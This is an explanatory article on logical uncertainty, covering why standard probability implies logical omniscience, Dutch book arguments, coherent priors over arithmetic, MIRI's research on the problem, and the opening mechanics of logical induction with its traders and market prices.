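# Logical uncertainty and the dispute over publishing research on it

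## What logical uncertainty is and why standard probability leaves it out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A mathematician has it if she accepts the axioms of arithmetic but does not know whether the twin prime conjecture follows from them. So does a programmer who can read every line of a program but has not run it and cannot tell what it will print. Statisticians and philosophers have worried about the problem since at least 1950, because the ordinary theory of probability does not account for it. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of future AI systems, adopted it as a research problem. There is also a small dispute over whether to publish such research. In forum comments from around 2011 to 2013, the cryptographer Wei Dai and a few others tentatively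 raised the possibility that publishing it could help people build dangerous AI. How serious that risk is depends on what the research is about.

Most people can't say whether a coin tossed in the next room landed heads, or whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Thinking harder won't reveal how the coin landed; somebody has to go and look. But the definition of pi already fixes the digit, so a person with enough time and paper could work it out by calculation alone.

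*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. The observer may be unable to predict the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss. This is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about which world one is in. The uncertainty is logical if the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and the observer has not done the calculation. Real cases usually involve both kinds. A poker player does not know which cards the opponent holds, and may also fail to see what hands those cards could make under rules the player knows.

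### Some vocabulary from logic

Axioms are the statements a theory starts from. The usual example of a theory in this literature is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. A statement is provable, or a theorem, if some proof ends with it, and refutable if its negation is provable.

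A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because in classical logic every statement follows from a single contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that a consistent theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

A function is computable if some program returns the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. The digits of pi, for example, are computable. A function is efficiently computable if some program computes it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A program can list every theorem of Peano arithmetic by checking all possible proofs, but no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is on the list.

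### How the probability axioms lead to omniscience

Nothing seems to stop anyone from saying "about 10%" when asked whether a distant digit of pi is a 7. The obstacle lies in the rules that probabilities have to obey. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives a compact version of those rules for statements in a formal language. A probability assignment P is coherent if

- P gives 1 to a trivial truth;
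- P gives equal values to equivalent statements;
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any A and B.

Now suppose A implies B. Then "A" and "A and B" are equivalent, so P(A) = P(A and B). Applying the last rule to B gives P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). The first term equals P(A) and the second cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A.

Under standard probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. This causes a problem when B is a theorem, because every statement implies it, even one as simple as 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of every theorem of arithmetic, whether or not anyone has found the proof.

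A reader who has not multiplied 317 by 489 might notice that 155,013 has the right last digit and a plausible size, and give the equation 317 × 489 = 155,013 a probability of 60%. The equation is correct, so it is a theorem, and a coherent reasoner gives it probability 1 even before doing the multiplication. The same reasoner gives 317 × 489 = 155,023 probability 0. If a program halts, the statement of its output is also a theorem, so a coherent reasoner who knows the code and the input is already certain of the output, even if the program would take a thousand years to run.

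This idealisation, in which the reasoner already believes every consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe such a reasoner through a character called Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he knows exactly which inputs produce which outputs in any given game, so he has to carry a complete copy of every game it might be.

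A coherent reasoner also cannot learn anything from a calculation, because Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, never moves a probability away from 1 or 0. Yet, as Yuan notes, people revise their mathematical beliefs simply because they have thought for a bit longer.

The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in the discussion below Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. They are 50% sure of it after seeing that it gives the right area for a cylinder, where the two ends are equal. A friend then points out that it also gives the right area for a flat ring when the height is zero. The person already knew the area of a ring and had the formula, so they have learned nothing new about the world, but their confidence should still rise. Corfield supposes a 10% chance that the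 formula is wrong and still passes the ring test. The probability of passing is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the revised probability that the formula is right is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. This is ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, but it only works if the person gave the formula less than probability 1 of passing the test. It is a theorem that the formula passes, so anyone who did that was violating the rules of coherence from the start.

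### The betting argument and the slow thinker

One response is to drop the rules. An argument due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti deters many people from doing so. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, counts it among the main sources of pressure to accept logical omniscience. The argument starts from the premise that if someone's credence in a claim (their degree of belief in it) is p, they should be willing to pay any price below p dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

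Suppose a man gives 60% to heads and 60% to tails on the same toss. He will pay 59 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 59 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. He spends $1.18 and collects $1, so he loses 18 cents however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose credences violate the probability rules is exposed to one, and proponents of the Dutch book argument conclude that such incoherent credences are irrational. James Joyce's parallel argument is based on accuracy instead of money. For any incoherent set of credences, another set is closer to the truth in every possible world.

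In the multiplication example, a woman who assigns a 60% probability to 317 × 489 = 155,013 assigns 40% to its being false. She will therefore pay 39 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the product is some other number. Because the equation is true, she loses 39 cents in every logically possible world, so she is as irrational as the man with the coin if the argument is taken literally.

This verdict is hard to believe because the two bookmakers need different knowledge. One can profit from the man using only the man's own numbers, without knowing anything about the coin, but the other has to know the product to profit from the woman. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that on de Finetti's formulation a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.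 Losing to such a bookmaker is much like losing a bet on a coin to someone who has already seen it, and is no sign of foolishness.

Pettigrew turns this into a principled reply, building on Ian Hacking's work from 1967. A sure loss is a loss in every possible world, so whether a bet is a sure loss depends on which worlds count as possible. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right. Hacking proposes counting the worlds that are personally possible, meaning those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. Before the woman does the multiplication, a world in which the product is 155,023 is still possible for her, and her ticket pays in that world, so she does not lose in every world that counts.

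Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and uses one to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The student begins unsure and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true. It would be odd to call any of this irrational, yet a probabilistically coherent student would have been certain of the formula before drawing the table.

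The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped build the theory, gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In Savage's example, a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox but could not show it.

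Some philosophers keep omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality, and Pettigrew himself holds that it remains correct for an agent with no limits on computation or storage. The disagreement is therefore about what the ideal implies for people and machines that do have limits, and here Hacking's side seems to have the stronger case. But relaxing the rules until a proof arrives makes the woman's 60% permissible without establishing whether it was a sensible number. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to Hacking and others, arguing that such proposals leave open how a reasoner should assign probabilities before it has the proof.

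### Undecidability, randomness and doubt about the axioms

Logical uncertainty is mostly about statements that can be proved or refuted with enough work, such as any claim about a product or a digit of pi. Undecidable statements, which can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms, are mostly a separate issue. Gödel's work shows that Peano arithmetic has them if it is consistent.

Ordinary probability handles undecidable statements well. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, the coherent probability assignments that accept a theory are exactly those that come from spreading probability over its models, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. A theorem is true in every model, so its probability is 1. An undecidable statement is true in some models and false in others, so its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A coherent reasoner may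 therefore doubt whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, but may not doubt the value of 317 × 489. People tend to have the opposite doubts, and many mathematicians are surer that arithmetic is consistent than that they have multiplied two long numbers correctly in their heads. Undecidability and logical uncertainty overlap in open conjectures. Someone who wonders about the twin prime conjecture does not know whether it is provable, refutable or neither, and that is itself a question about what the axioms imply.

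Most people asked for the 10^100th digit of pi (10^100 is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) would spread their belief evenly over the ten possibilities. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the same answer for an artificial reasoner, which should assign roughly 10% to a 7 if it has observed, without proving it, that the digits tend to be evenly spread. Yet, as Yuan stresses, nothing about this is random. The digit has one particular value, and nobody has even proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed in the long run. Similarly, a large number N is either prime or not, but before anyone tries to divide it, a reasonable probability that it is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. These probabilities describe the reasoner's state of knowledge, as do probabilities about a coin that has already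 landed in the next room. The coin's position is also fixed, but the reasoner would find it out by looking rather than by thinking.

A person may also be unsure whether some axiom is true, or whether classical logic is the right logic. Pettigrew separates this kind of doubt from his own subject. He cites work by Robbie Williams on someone who does not know which logic is correct but knows what follows from what in each candidate, and who is therefore logically omniscient in the sense that matters here. Pettigrew's student, by contrast, fully accepts classical logic but does not know what it implies. Standard methods can also handle a reasoner who adopts a new axiom. In Yuan's example, someone who believes Peano arithmetic and then comes to believe that it is consistent discards the models in which it is not.

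### How MIRI posed the problem

The study of logical uncertainty predates MIRI. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked there, trace it back to Bernoulli and George Boole, and trace the practice of assigning probabilities directly to logical sentences to Jerzy Łoś and Gaifman in the 1950s and 1960s. MIRI made the problem part of a research programme on AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists it as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents.

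One illustration is a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated contraption that carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knew the machine would also know where the ball comes out. A real reasoner could know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will take.

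An obvious fix is to let the reasoner consider worlds in which the machine does something it cannot in fact do. Soares and Fallenstein drew two technical problems from this idea. The first, "Impossible Possibilities", is the question of what such worlds are. The standard answer treats each one as a complete and consistent assignment of true and false to all sentences. No limited reasoner can check that much consistency, so they suggested an approximation that allows any assignment until a contradiction is found. The second, "Logical Priors", is the question of what probabilities the reasoner should start from, which it must at least be able to approximate. They said it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or possible in such a starting point. They were also unsure whether probabilities over logical sentences capture how a realistic agent would reason, but they thought sentences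 were a useful place to begin because the language of arithmetic is rich enough to express a claim such as "the ball leaves by the top chute".

The same two researchers expanded on this in the report *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*. The abstract in MIRI's announcement, *New report* (9 January 2015), describes the goal as a system that can reason as if it knows a programming language and a program "without knowing what the program outputs". It adds that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed. Logical uncertainty was still on Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 list of open problems, as the question of how to combine logic with probability.

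Soares and Fallenstein said they wanted a theory of logical uncertainty to help make agents' reasoning reliable. They argue that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty when it works out the consequences of a plan, the effects of running some software or the implications of an observation, and that nobody can check whether it does this in a trustworthy way without knowing what trustworthy would mean. They did not expect the theory to be a program that could be run in practice, and they compare it to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of ideal chess play. That account relied on searching a tree of all possible moves, which no machine can build in full, but without the idea of such a tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program. They also wanted the theory as a foundation for other work, including the study of agents that must treat their own decisions as logical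 facts, because game theory and Bayesian networks both assume omniscience.

Soares and Fallenstein also say that they chose problems for the agenda that are useful for designing aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. An aligned system here is a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues goals that are good for people. They give little argument that logical uncertainty meets this standard. They also write that almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning must be done under logical uncertainty, and a theory of something that every capable system has to do might well be useful to people who want capability and care little about alignment.

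## What a good reasoner should believe about unproved claims

Building a theory of logical uncertainty requires knowing what would count as success. The rules of probability already describe good beliefs about coins and dice, but they require a reasoner to be certain of every theorem, including those it hasn't proved. Researchers have mostly listed properties that a sensible reasoner's beliefs should have, then looked for conflicts between them. Garrabrant and colleagues collect at least ten such properties in *Logical Induction*, some of them decades old. One is calibration, which means that about 30% of the claims a reasoner puts at 30% should turn out to be true. Another is non-dogmatism, which means that a reasoner should give probability 0 only to claims it has refuted and 1 only to claims it has proved. It therefore shouldn't be certain about the twin prime conjecture until someone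 settles it.

Two of the oldest requirements conflict. The probabilities should be coherent, and a program should be able to calculate them, since otherwise no machine could use them.

### Coherence over a whole theory

In 1964, Gaifman applied coherence to all the sentences of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, at once. A probability assignment P is coherent over the theory if it gives 1 to every sentence the theory proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes, and if it follows the addition rule, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

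His result about spreading probability over models can be stated equivalently using only sentences. In this form, every coherent P is a weighted mixture of complete consistent extensions of the theory. Such an extension is made by adding sentences to the theory, without producing a contradiction, until it contains every sentence or its negation. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent P as the state a reasoner could reach by thinking forever, proving everything provable and refuting everything refutable.

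### Why no program can be coherent

Suppose a program computed a coherent probability function P over Peano arithmetic, returning an exact fraction for every sentence. We list the sentences as S1, S2, S3 and so on. P(S1) and P(not S1) add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. We keep the likelier of the two, or S1 if they tie, and call it K1. Next we compare P(K1 and S2) with P(K1 and not S2). By the addition rule, these add up to P(K1), so the larger is at least 1/4, and we keep S2 or its negation accordingly. If we continue down the list, the conjunction of the sentences kept after n steps has a probability of at least 1/2^n.

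That number shrinks quickly but never reaches 0. The kept sentences therefore never contradict Peano arithmetic, because the theory would then refute their conjunction and P would have to give it 0. Every theorem is kept, because its negation always has probability 0. For every other sentence, either it or its negation is kept. Since a program can carry out each step, a program can also tell which sentences are in the collection. The result is a complete, consistent and computable extension of Peano arithmetic. But the Gödel-Rosser theorem, J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's work, shows that any consistent extension of Peano arithmetic whose axioms a program can list leaves some sentence undecided. So no program computes a coherent P.

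Each comparison has to take the earlier choices into account. If exactly one of three sentences is true and each has probability 1/3, judging them separately would mean keeping all three negations, which is a contradiction. The argument still holds if the program returns ever better approximations to P instead of exact fractions, because the same construction works if one keeps any option that the program can confirm has more than a third of the remaining probability.

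Adding randomness does not help. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* notes that consistent outcomes have measure zero in any computable distribution, so a program that settled every sentence using coin flips would have zero probability of producing a consistent list.

### Building a theory from random sentences

A program can still approach a coherent assignment P over time. After n rounds of computation, the program gives each sentence A a probability M_n(A). It approximates P if, for every sentence A, M_n(A) converges to P(A) as n grows.

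Abram Demski proposed an assignment of this kind in 2012. The procedure starts with the axioms of a theory and draws sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely. It adds each sentence that is consistent with everything collected so far and discards the rest. As the drawing continues forever, the collection becomes, in the limit, a complete consistent extension of the theory. Demski's prior probability for a sentence A is the chance that A ends up in the collection. Because every run produces such an extension, the prior is a mixture of the sort Gaifman described and is therefore coherent. It is also non-dogmatic, since any sentence that the axioms do not refute has some chance of being the first one drawn.

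No program can perform the consistency check. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that the prior needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A real program can only search for contradictions among proofs up to some length, then check longer proofs in later rounds. With more computation, it approximates Demski's process more closely.

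### Conditioning on more and more truths

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has checked billions of even numbers without finding an exception will probably feel more confident in it, and it seems reasonable to ask that this confidence approach 1 in the limit if the conjecture is true. The conjecture is a Π1 statement, meaning that it says every whole number passes some test that a program can carry out. A Π2 statement says that every number can be paired with another so that the pair passes such a test. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 statement because it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

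Marcus Hutter and three colleagues wanted probabilities that allow universal statements to be confirmed, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that probabilities meeting all of their criteria exist. At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski found a serious drawback to this kind of confirmation. According to the abstract of their report, which MIRI released in December 2014, if probabilities converge to 1 on true Π1 statements and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 statements must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

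Suppose a program's probabilities converge to a coherent P that gives 1 to every true Π1 statement. If a Π2 statement is false, some number n has no partner. The statement that n has no partner is a true Π1 statement, so P gives it 1 and gives the Π2 statement 0. Now suppose P gave at least 1% to every true Π2 statement. One could then tell true Π2 statements from false ones by calling a statement true whenever its current probability was above 0.5%. The verdict might change many times, but it would eventually be right and stay right. Computability theory rules out any program that does this for all Π2 statements, so P must give some true Π2 statement less than 1%. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

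A reasoner built to become certain of Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true, would be nearly certain that some truths with the same form as the twin prime conjecture are false. Demski's prior avoids this by never becoming certain of statements like Goldbach's. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is another such Π1 statement, which says that no proof in the theory ends in a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, it cannot refute the claim that it is inconsistent, so some runs of Demski's process draw that claim early and keep it. Checking more proofs does not change the probability that the theory is consistent, because each result ("this proof does not end in a contradiction") is a theorem and already has probability 1.

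Demski had thought about modifying the prior to allow such confirmation. In *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a discussion Laurent (2013) opened, Demski reported that Sawin had shown this led to bad results, and that workshop participants had decided the condition Hutter's group used was probably a bad idea. Garrabrant and colleagues reach a similar verdict in *Logical Induction*, citing Sawin and Demski for the claim that the proposal by Hutter's group has no computable approximation.

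Conditioning can also go wrong when someone else, a "troll", chooses which truths the reasoner hears. Suppose a reasoner begins with a computable prior and updates by Bayes' theorem whenever it sees a proof. It gives 50% each to two claims, A and B, and treats them as independent, so "A and not B" has probability 25%. It then learns that A implies B. This rules out "A and not B", so A falls from 50% to 33% and B rises from 50% to 67%. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the Banach-Tarski paradox as a real example. The axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, and some people trust the axiom less once they learn this. A troll can push a claim's probability down by showing that it implies many other claims, then push it back up by showing that many other claims imply it. The paper's proof needs a more careful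 choice of implications, but the troll never has to say anything false, and the reasoner's beliefs may never settle.

Sam Eisenstat later found a construction that, combined with a suitable way of updating, resists trolling and converges to a coherent distribution. The construction, presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, keeps Demski's random drawing but checks only for contradictions in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Other limits on conditioning remain. Several known coherent assignments reserve probability 1 for provable sentences, but *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* proves that this can't be extended to conditional probabilities. A coherent rule that assigns a probability to every sentence given any consistent theory must sometimes give probability 1 to a sentence that the theory doesn't prove.

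### Respecting implications before the proofs arrive

A reasoner whose probabilities are coherent in the limit can still have badly wrong probabilities at any particular time. A program could give 100% to both "this computation outputs an even number" and "this computation outputs an odd number" for a million rounds, then run the computation in the next round and correct both numbers. It would still be coherent in the limit. But the purpose of the probabilities is to guide the reasoner before it has run the computation. MIRI gives the example of an agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular dataset. The agent could run both to find out which is faster, but by then it would no longer need the answer.

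One repair, used in Demski's approximation, is to require M_n to assign probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. It has the same defect, because a theorem's probability can be arbitrary until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

*Inductive Coherence* asks for more. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can print them in order and reach the nth in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

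- M_n gives a plain contradiction a probability that tends to 0.
- If a quickly computable sequence of sentences has the property that each one provably implies the next, then the probability that M_n gives to the nth sentence converges.
- If A_n, B_n and C_n come from three quickly computable sequences, and the theory proves for every n that exactly one of them is true, then M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) tends to 1.

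For the parity example, let A_n be the statement that the nth program on some list outputs an even number, B_n that it outputs an odd number, and C_n that it does neither. Exactly one of these is true, so by the third condition their probabilities tend to a total of 1. The probabilities of A_n and B_n therefore eventually can't add up to much more than 1, even if every program on the list takes far too long to run.

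The same condition applies to equivalent claims. Suppose A_n and B_n are provably equivalent for every n, but the proofs grow so fast that nobody could ever write out the later ones. Exactly one of A_n, "not A_n" and a contradiction is true, and the same holds if B_n replaces A_n as the first claim. The probabilities in each set of three therefore tend to a total of 1, and subtracting one total from the other shows that the difference between M_n(A_n) and M_n(B_n) tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the probabilities of any quickly computable sequence of theorems tend to 1, and that an inductively coherent M is coherent in the limit.

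A variant of Demski's prior is a program that meets all three conditions. It draws random programs instead of random sentences and treats each one's output as a list of claims. In round n it draws 2^n programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and adds a program's whole list to a collection unless it finds a contradiction using proofs of length up to 2^n. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the collection.

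To see why this picks up patterns early, consider a program that only prints "exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it takes 20 bits to write, each draw has at least about a one in a million chance of producing it. By round 30 there are over a billion draws, so it is almost certain to appear. It prints only theorems, so it can't contradict a consistent collection. Inconsistent lists may enter the collection before it at first, but longer searches for contradictions eventually remove them. From then on the collection contains the pattern for every n the program has reached, including cases whose proofs are still far beyond reach. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post with an early version of this proof, credits the proof mainly to Benja Fallenstein.

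Drawing programs at random also helps with theories that have infinitely many axioms, such as Peano arithmetic. A reasoner that gave each axiom an independent probability of 99% would give the first thousand together a probability of less than 1 in 20,000, and the whole theory a probability of 0. But a single short program can print all the axioms, so the modified prior can give the whole theory a positive probability.

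The guarantee of "before the proof arrives" refers only to the number of rounds the reasoner needs. A single round may take exponential time or longer, so nobody could run this program on a serious problem. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* raises a further doubt about its use for empirical questions. It argues that the prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs, but describes this argument as a proof sketch with a hole.

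The modified prior also fails to give sensible probabilities for the distant digits of pi. *Inductive Coherence* says there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent M to assign 10% to the claim that the 10^100th digit is a 7. In the modified prior, the probability depends on whether the random programs print that claim or its negation first, and nothing makes the claim come first one time in ten.

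### Matching frequencies

When a reasoner has no specific information about a claim, it should assign the claim a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. *Logical Induction* traces this requirement back to Savage in 1967. The hard part is deciding which claims are similar. The claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is 7 belongs with claims that other digits are 7, about 10% of which are true, but it also belongs with claims that take fewer than a hundred characters to write, and to many other groups.

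In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) turned the requirement into a concrete test. Benford's law says that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the leading digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Powers of 3 provably obey the law. Of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with 1.

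The Benford test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first member is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. In arrow notation, the nth member is 3 ↑^n 3, where each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. Nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of the third member or any later one. For a reasoner with limited time, the only sensible probability that such a number begins with a 1 seems to be about 30.1%. A program passes the test if it works within a set time limit and its probabilities for "the nth member begins with a 1" tend to log10(2), or about 0.30103, as n grows.

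A programmer could pass the test by typing in the number 0.30103, so the paper also defines a general version. It calls a set of provable or refutable sentences an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if their truth values look like flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. More exactly, when any short, fast program picks out sentences from the set, the share of true ones among the first m it picks must stay close to p. The allowed error shrinks roughly as 1/√m and is larger for longer programs. Real coin flips satisfy this definition with probability 1. To pass the general test, a program must assign probabilities that tend to p on every irreducible pattern.

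The paper's algorithm passes the test by comparing groups of sentences. To judge a candidate probability for a sentence, it searches for a short program Y that selects a group containing the sentence and having an observed share of true sentences far from the candidate. It then searches for another short program X that narrows Y's group to one that still contains the sentence but has a share close to the candidate. The algorithm returns the candidate for which the worst Y provides the least evidence against it after the best X has narrowed Y's group.

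Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern in which about 30.1% of the sentences are true. When the algorithm tests 30.1% as a candidate probability, a program that recognises the pattern can serve as X against any Y, because about 30.1% of the sentences are true in every part of the pattern that can be identified quickly. When it tests 50%, the same program can serve as Y, and no short X can find a part of the pattern where half the sentences are true. As the evidence grows, the algorithm's estimate moves towards 30.1%, even though nobody tells it in advance which claims are similar.

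The proof covers irreducible patterns in general. The claim that the algorithm passes the original Benford test also depends on the very plausible conjecture that the leading digits of 3 ↑^n 3 form such a pattern. The algorithm also converges to 1 on provable sentences and 0 on refutable ones, if it considers them with longer and longer strings of double negations in front. It may not converge at all on undecidable sentences.

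The 2016 follow-up, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor), studies the same task as a machine learning problem. A forecaster sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of large ones. It eventually gets feedback on each prediction, but there is no limit to how long that can take.

When answers arrive long after the forecasts, it is hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose a single hidden coin fixes the answers to a thousand questions, and nobody sees any answers until all the forecasts are in. The best forecast is 50% every time, but a rival that confidently predicts "yes" to everything has a 50% chance of a perfect record. If each later batch of questions is much larger than the one before, the latest batch dominates the average, so the luck never averages out. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an optimal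 forecaster's average regret, meaning how far it falls behind the best available rival, may not go to zero. Their algorithm instead scores forecasters on sparse subsequences of predictions that are independent of one another. Its predictions converge to the best ones possible given the process that generates the answers, but the paper gives only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

### Why the two solutions did not combine

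MIRI announced the two 2016 papers together as solutions to separate halves of the problem, and said they appeared "quite difficult to reconcile". *Inductive Coherence* belongs to work that combines logic with probability, and the paper on delayed feedback belongs to online learning. The methods that solved one half did not seem to help with the other.

Some claims require a reasoner both to match frequencies and to respect logical relations. Let A_n say that the nth digit of pi is a 7. Let B_n be a complicated statement about some other computation that is provably equivalent to A_n, where a fast program can list the pairs but the proofs are enormously long. A good reasoner should give A_n about 10% because of the frequency of 7s, and B_n about 10% because of the equivalence. An inductively coherent program will bring the two probabilities together, but possibly at 50%. A program that matches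 frequencies will arrive at 10% for A_n if the digits behave like random ones, but its guarantee covers only sentences that belong to a suitable pattern. Its probabilities for other sentences are not guaranteed to respect the logical relations between them.

The Benford paper had asked in 2015 whether one program could both pass its general test and converge to a coherent assignment of probabilities to all sentences. Later in 2016, researchers at MIRI found a criterion, logical induction, that met both requirements.

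## Logical induction

Logical induction uses the bets of the Dutch book argument but considers fewer bookmakers. It requires that no efficient betting strategy with a limited amount to lose can win without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues published this condition in 2016, together with a program that satisfies it. Their paper lists seventeen requirements that researchers had proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the program to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of these requirements, and proved that it meets ten more as a result.

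### Theorems, prices and worlds

The theory divides time into days. On day n, a "deductive process" outputs a finite list of sentences, D_n, which includes every sentence from earlier days. The process is like a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters, so a short theorem may take many days to appear if its shortest proof is long.

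The reasoner publishes its beliefs on the same schedule. On day n, a program gives every sentence A a number P_n(A) between 0 and 1, which serves as both a probability and a price. A share in A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. If P_n(A) is 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell shares in A for 75 cents that day. The sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on is called a market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. Each column records what the reasoner believes so far, not what it could work out with more time.

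The theory also needs a rule for what a share is worth before anyone has settled the sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that under the simplest rule, paying out when a proof appears, prices would measure whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. Neither an undecidable sentence nor its negation would ever pay out, so shares in both would be worthless, even though one of the two is true and their probabilities should add up to 1.

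Logical induction instead values shares in "worlds", each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is propositionally consistent if its labels respect "and", "or" and "not", so that "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true. It is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes everything in D_n true. A plausible world can still get arithmetic wrong. For example, one in which 317 × 489 = 155,023 can remain plausible until the deductive process publishes something that rules it out. Plausible worlds closely resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds, which a person has not yet ruled out, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their approach similar to his in spirit.

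### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that each day issues a strategy for buying and selling shares. A trader is efficient if the number of steps it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader that can add, and that values Goldbach's conjecture at less than 98 cents, might buy four shares in the first sentence, sell three in the second and sell one in the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. In any world where 1 + 1 = 2, its holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so it gains at least 53 cents.

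A trader's orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in an order. This restriction is needed because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", which Gödel's methods make it possible to write in arithmetic. If its price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and worth buying, but at 50 cents or more it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every possible price. A continuous trader has to pass through a price where it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

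After n days of trading, a trader's net cash plus the value of its shares in a world W is written W(T_1 + ... + T_n), where T_i stands for its trades on day i. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, for every n and every W plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 100. Until then the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so on day 99 the trader could be down $49.50. From day 100, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day without end.

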